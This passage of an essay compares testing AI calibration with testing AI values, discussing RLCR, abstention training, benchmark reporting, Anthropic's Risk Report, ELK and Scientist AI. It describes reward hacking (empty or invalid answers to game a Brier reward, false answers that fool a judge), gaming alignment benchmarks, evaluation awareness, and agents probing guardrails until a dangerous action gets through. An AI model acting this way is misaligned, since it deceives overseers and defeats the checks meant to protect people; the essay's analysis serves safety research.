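Within the training domain, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions its ECE was 0.21 to 0.25, which is still high but much better than with the correctness reward alone. The classifier did about as well as RLCR within the training domain, and on mathematics it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's clearest advantages are that it does better on unfamiliar questions and needs no second large model to serve as the classifier.

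The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. RLCR also improved calibration in two other models, but less in Qwen3-8B, where the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness reward.

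Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences in competing answers were consistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in the different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on other questions, so it sometimes had high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. ECE doesn't measure this, because it is calculated from only one answer to each question.

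### When the score improves and the answers don't

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward consisting only of the Brier term. The model soon learned to give empty or trivial answers at a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was 0, and its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0. When they used the same reward to train only the analysis and confidence, and not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

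They tested the logarithmic version of RLCR on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer at zero confidence. As expected from the table of rewards, the model chose the invalid answer nearly every time, while the version with the Brier term made real predictions and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't fall back on invalid answers. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE 0.07, slightly worse than with the Brier term. A model may therefore not exploit a flawed reward even when it could, so a successful trial on one set of questions doesn't show that the reward is safe on another.

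A calibration score can also improve by accident. One version of the mathematics model, briefly fine-tuned before RLCR, had the best ECE on other questions (0.18), but its accuracy was only 43.8%, lower than the base model's. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the instructions raised its accuracy to 49.8%, and its ECE worsened to 0.21.

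Errors in grading are harder to detect, because the reward depends on whether the grader marks an answer right, not on whether it is right. Suppose a judge model accepts a certain persuasive but false answer 90% of the time and the best honest answer 60% of the time. RLCR gives an expected reward of 0.81 for the false answer and 0.36 for the honest one. The model would learn to give the false answer with a confidence of 0.9, and it would appear perfectly calibrated in a test that used the same judge. Because marking errors can make training unstable, Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics problems to those with numerical answers, which are easier to mark than most real questions.

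### Training for ranking and abstention

The reward in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* depends on the order of the model's confidences, not on whether they are accurate probabilities. During training, the method pools answers to several questions and ranks them by stated confidence. Each answer's rank sets a weight, which is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. With ten answers, the weight is 2.93 for the most confident, 0.65 for the sixth most confident and 0.1 for the least confident. AURC gives mistakes these same weights, but it gives right answers none, so the model would have little to learn from them under plain AURC.

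The paper reports a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than either the correctness reward or RLCR achieves, both inside and outside the training domain. The resulting confidences aren't meant to be probabilities, so users need labelled answers to choose a threshold. The reward may also push confidences to extremes. If an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, ranking it higher increases the reward on average, whether its chance of being correct is 60% or 90%. The reward for each answer taken alone therefore gives little reason to distinguish the two.

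Other methods reward the model for saying "I don't know". Damani and colleagues tested a version that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on other questions, better than with the correctness reward but much worse than with RLCR. This is expected, because the model only learns from this reward whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

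Abstention training can also stop a model from improving. The training often compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the average reward. Once every reply to a hard question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question. Zhang and colleagues note that when researchers fine-tune a model on examples of when to abstain, the examples reflect what the model knew when they were collected, so they go out of date if the model learns more.

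Zhang and colleagues' alternative is to train only for accuracy and use a separate confidence threshold to decide when to abstain. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, consistent with the earlier evidence on post-training, but a new probe fitted to the model's internal activations after training largely made up for this. Across several confidence signals, accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage. A developer who can fit and store such a probe may therefore not need the model to report its confidence well, but someone who sees only the model's text can't use this method.

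### What developers leave out of their reports

It is hard to know how much of this applies to the leading proprietary models. Most of the controlled training experiments above used open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, but outsiders can't see how a newer model would compare unless its developer releases the base model or publishes the results.

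Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine public reports they reviewed in 2026, though they may have missed isolated cases. The reports cover GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3, and each gives results on dozens of benchmarks. The developers may measure calibration privately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission to convention rather than difficulty.

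One proposal is to include a calibration score with every benchmark result, add a column for it to leaderboards, and have reviewers treat its absence as a flaw. This would be easier to adopt than the penalties Kalai and colleagues want, because existing accuracy scores would stay comparable, and a benchmark could do both. But if leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy, developers would have less reason to improve their calibration scores. If they did compete on calibration and the column contained only ECE, they could easily exploit it by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Leaderboards would therefore also need a Brier score or a measure of how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

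## Why uncertainty is easier to test than values

A developer who wants to add a calibration score to an existing benchmark already has the answer key. To add a score for good values, the developer would first have to decide which answers are correct and whose opinion they should reflect. This is much of why researchers want to test uncertainty, although some of the advantages are smaller than they first appear.

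### Calibration as one part of honesty

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an AI assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They treat calibration as part of honesty. They consider honesty more objective than the other two criteria, so developers may be able to do more of the honesty training without human input, for instance by calibrating a model's factual claims.

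They made that remark about training and don't say that honesty is easier to test. That still seems a reasonable inference, because a label that a program can assign during training works just as well in a test. They also say that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" treats calibration as only one part of honesty. Under its definition, an assistant should also avoid deceiving people and be open about its own abilities and knowledge, not merely imitate the replies expected from a humble expert. A chatbot that sells used cars could attach an accurate probability to every answer it gives and never mention that a car has been in a flood. It would still be perfectly calibrated, because the test includes only the answers it gave.

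A calibrated model's stated confidence can also leave out information that the model contains. If the model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its scores are the same whether or not its internal activations separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Truthfulness, belief and negligence

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that says only what is true and an honest system as one that says only what it believes. Truthfulness can be checked against the facts alone, but to check honesty, an evaluator must first decide what "belief" means for a machine and then find out what the system believes. Evans and colleagues also warn that if developers reward a false statement, a system that has to pass honesty checks has an incentive to start believing it. They call this "strategic delusion" and prefer truthfulness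 as the standard partly because it avoids the problem. Calibration tests have the same advantage because they require no assumption about belief.

Evans and colleagues reject a standard that would forbid only harmful falsehoods, because an investigator would have to trace the effects of each statement, and some victims never learn that a system deceived them. Perfect truthfulness is impossible, so they propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary systems should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false.

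Applying this standard requires a probability. Suppose a system makes a claim that turns out to be false. If good current systems would have given the claim a 97% chance of being true, the error was probably bad luck. If they would have given it 60%, the system should not have stated it as a fact. These probabilities are useful to a regulator only if they are calibrated. The regulator must also decide what counts as "unacceptably likely", because no calibration measure can set that limit. A 3% chance of error may be fine for a film's release date but not for a drug interaction.

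Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the institution that judges what is true and use it for propaganda or censorship. Benchmark makers can mostly avoid contested questions, but a regulator often can't.

### How far the advantages go

The most obvious advantage of testing uncertainty is that testers can check answers against the world. This is clearest for forecasts, because the result of an election doesn't depend on what the tester thinks. It is less clear for an exam such as Humanity's Last Exam, where experts dispute some of the official answers, but more research can resolve many of these disputes. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether an assistant should help someone plan a dangerous solo climb may already agree on every fact, including the risk of death, so they can't settle the question by looking something up. Askell and colleagues expect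 views of what is harmful to vary between people and cultures.

A proper scoring rule also gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability, so the model's target is known even when nobody knows the lowest achievable score on a given set of questions.

No measure comparable to calibration error or the Brier score exists for values. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues list questions that their definition of alignment leaves open, including whether an AI system should go by people's preferences, their idealized preferences, their wellbeing or an ethical ranking, whose views should count, and how to combine the views of several people. More data won't necessarily show how to combine people's views on, for example, whether an assistant should refuse a risky request, comply with a warning, or simply comply.

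| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Warn | Comply |
| Ben | Warn | Comply | Refuse |
| Cleo | Comply | Refuse | Warn |

Whatever the assistant does, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. If it refuses, Ben and Cleo would rather it complied. If it complies, Ana and Ben would rather it gave a warning. If it gives a warning, Ana and Cleo would rather it refused. Even a tester who knows all three rankings can't say which response deserves full marks until someone chooses a rule for combining them.

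The case for uncertainty is weaker on the effort that testing takes. Anyone with saved confidences and labels can recalculate a Brier score in seconds, but many safety tests are just as easy to repeat. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only predefined, known risks, often with a fixed list of prompts. A list of harmful requests takes no more effort to run than trivia questions do.

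Only 33 of the 210 listed benchmarks search for new forms of a risk people already anticipate, and only two look for risks nobody foresaw. A tester can limit a claim about calibration to a stated set of questions, and the claim will still be useful to people who ask similar ones. But people who say a system has good values usually mean that it will behave well in situations no one has thought to test.

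Safety tests also produce numbers. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The resulting numbers are hard to interpret because halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

Suppose a model complies with 2% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. On a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, it will give about two harmful replies per 100,000 requests. On a service where one request in 100 is harmful, it will give about 20. ECE also depends on the choice of questions, but it is easier to interpret because it measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

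Using the measures also requires a value judgement, because someone must choose the penalty for a wrong answer. A hospital that fears lawsuits may want a very high penalty, while a patient with no other source of advice may want a lower one. Neither choice changes whether answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time, so the hospital and the patient can agree on how accurate the confidence scores are even if they disagree about the penalty. It is much harder to separate measurement from value judgement when testing the system's values.

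### Rare cases and conduct

Calibration and the Brier score are averages. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a follow-up to the work by Askell and colleagues, also focuses on its models' average behaviour and lists this as a limitation. An assistant that behaves well in 99,999 conversations but deletes a company's records in the next would still have an excellent average. The paper also acknowledges that alignment "may be difficult and ambiguous to assess" and that the training may have made the models aligned only on the surface.

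A test of values also needs evidence of what a system does, because a system can describe the right action and then take a different one. The models in RiskEval showed a similar gap when they ignored their own stated confidence, but the testers could use the penalty to calculate what a consistent model would have done. They would have no such formula for deciding whether an AI agent respected privacy when it handled someone's email.

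Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts this harder kind of assessment. Among other things, it considers whether the company's own models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that their developer didn't intend. The argument is a chain of claims with verbal ratings. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to cause misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Each of these alone gets a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

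How to combine such ratings depends on how independent the pieces of evidence are, which is a matter of judgement. Suppose we start from even odds, and each of two pieces of evidence cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of five. If they are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 4%. If both rely on the same assumption, such as that the models don't realize they are being tested, the second may add nothing, which would leave the probability at about 17%. Anthropic lists models' awareness of evaluations among the limitations of its argument.

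According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's overall rating of this risk rose from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Nobody can check whether these ratings are calibrated, because that would take many similar ratings with known outcomes. There are only a few, and they are about an event that may never happen.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would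 detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. The review also covers more than values, since risk depends on capabilities and monitoring too. Even so, it shows how unsettled this kind of testing is. Two groups of specialists gave similar ratings for different reasons, and one doubted that the other's methods would have picked up a worse answer. People who disagree about how to bin predictions for ECE can at least calculate it both ways and compare.

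Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the models to game them. Cotra, who has worked on another METR investigation, considers most company claims about this risk too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so other scientists can form their own views. This would make tests of misalignment a little more like tests of calibration, where outsiders can redo the calculation.

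Good behaviour in current models may also be weak evidence of how later ones will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

### Have language models already made values easy to specify?

Some researchers think that language models have already solved much of the problem of stating what people value. Matthew Barnett argues this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), addressed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story in which someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish left out that she should be unhurt, and a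 complete wish would also have to include everything else the person cares about.

GPT-4 usually understands such unstated conditions. Barnett argues that it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and can do so openly when asked. A developer could therefore have a model rate possible outcomes and use the ratings as an adequate stand-in for human values. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, and he treats getting an AI to care as a separate problem. He argues that MIRI's researchers expected both problems to be hard, and that one now looks easier than they expected.

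Soares replied that he had never thought the hard part was getting an AI to understand human values. He had warned in an earlier paper that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. In his view, specifying values means identifying something that a very powerful system could safely pursue, and answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not achieve that.

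Suppose a model rates plans sensibly except for one in 10,000, which is terrible but gets a very high rating. A tester who checks 1,000 random plans has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A system that searches a million plans for the highest rating will come across about 100 of the terrible ones, and could easily choose one. Confident mistakes do similar damage in selective prediction, but a tester can count them by checking the model's most confident answers. Checking the highest-rated plans is harder, because the tester would need to recognize a terrible plan that looks excellent.

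Barnett asked Soares to name a kind of moral reasoning that people could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written before about 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He wanted to see whether it would come up with indirect solutions on its own, such as having the machine work out what people would want after careful reflection. But he thought this would only tangentially test the relevant ability. He also thinks that choosing what an AI should pursue is less than 20% of the problem, and that the rest is how to make it pursue anything in particular.

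Barnett seems right about everyday moral judgements, which models now handle well enough for testers to use them routinely. This does little to answer Soares, because ordinary dilemmas don't show what happens when a system searches hard for a high rating. After a long exchange, they still had no experiment that both would accept as decisive, whereas someone who doubts that a model is calibrated can run a test that would settle the question.

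### Predicting a judgement and sharing it

Testers can apply proper scoring rules to moral questions if the model predicts what people will say. A tester could ask the model for the probability that a randomly chosen person would find an action acceptable, collect that person's answer and calculate a Brier score. Askell and colleagues did something close to this with preference models, which estimate which of two responses people will prefer. On a test of summaries similar to those in the training data, all but the smallest model were very well calibrated.

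Measuring calibration on predictions of people's judgements is a good test of how well a model knows those judgements, but a model can know them without being guided by them. A company that wants to hide a fee benefits from an accurate estimate that 70% of customers would object to it. A program that sends fraudulent messages works better if it can predict who will reply, so improving its calibration makes it more harmful. This is another reason to be careful about presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

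The score also doesn't measure whether a moral judgment is correct. If 70% of people find an action acceptable, the best prediction is 0.7, even if the majority is wrong.

### Where people cannot check the answers

All these measures depend on correctness labels, which people will be less able to supply as AI systems become more capable. Evans and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, human judges would be like a hunter-gatherer asked to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

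*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes the Alignment Research Center's work on this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to follow, and they can see the diamond only through a camera. A thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens can steal it without changing what people see. The developers would like to train a "reporter" that has access to everything the guard system has worked out and truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

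A reporter trained on questions that people have labelled could become either a *direct translator*, which reports what the guard system has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the camera would conclude. As long as the people are right, the two give identical answers and get identical scores. When people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it repeats them. Suppose people label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 50 of them wrong, and both reporters always state a confidence of 1.

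| Reporter | Really right | Right according to the labels | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 950 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Human simulator | 950 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The human simulator gets perfect scores, and the reporter that is always right looks slightly overconfident. Training on either score would push the reporter towards answers that match what people believe.

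The Alignment Research Center considered about a dozen remedies and found none entirely satisfactory. One is to have a skilled operator stage thefts that fool ordinary observers, and to label them according to what the operator knows happened. This would catch a reporter that simulates the observers, but perhaps not one that simulates the operator. A very capable system may also find tricks that no operator would think of. Another remedy is to favour simpler reporters, on the theory that translating the guard system's concepts is simpler than simulating a whole person. That could fail if the concepts are so foreign that translating them is harder.

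Some labels don't depend on what anyone believes when the model answers. Forecasts eventually turn out true or false, and a computer can check a formal proof that no person could follow. Evans and colleagues also suggest that people could judge difficult claims with help from other AI systems. These methods let testers measure calibration on questions somewhat too hard for them to answer themselves, but many important questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy, never get a label.

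Tests of values have the same weakness because they also usually rely on people approving of what they see. But uncertainty can be tested on many questions with reliable labels, and testers can try to extend their methods from those to questions without them.

### Prediction without goals

If prediction is easier to test than values, one response is to build systems that only predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When the data fit several theories, the probabilities should reflect the remaining uncertainty. The system would have no goals in the world, so its developers wouldn't have to give it the right ones.

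Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high.

The guardrail would still depend on people's values, because people would have to define harm and choose the limit. Setting the limit is also hard because small risks add up over many actions. If the limit is 1%, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day that each have a 0.5% chance of causing harm, a perfectly calibrated guardrail will allow about five harmful actions a day.

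Calibration on ordinary actions may not be enough for a guardrail either. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one gets through will tend to find the ones whose danger the guardrail underestimates. The guardrail's estimates could be accurate on average over all actions but far too low for those the agent takes.

An older objection to AI systems that only answer questions is that people won't be content with them. Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems able to act will be more useful and profitable, and will learn better because they can choose what to try. A user could also turn a predictor into something like an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out, and asking again. These objections mean that a predictor might not prevent others from building dangerous agents, but they don't show that the predictor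 itself is dangerous.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system predicted that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicted that the bank was safe, the bank might survive. Either forecast would get a good Brier score if it came true this way, so the score alone does not favor the harmless one.

A more modest view is that work on calibration complements work on values. Evans and colleagues say this of truthfulness, which they treat as a separate problem from alignment. A powerful truthful system could help people find out which actions would serve their aims, and methods for aligning a system could help make one truthful. They suggest that truthfulness might be a useful intermediate goal for alignment research because it is clearer and narrower than alignment.

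Even if a plan's estimated 2% chance of causing a blackout is well calibrated, residents may reasonably disagree about whether the city should go ahead. But if the estimate should have been 20%, they will be judging the plan on a tenth of its actual risk.
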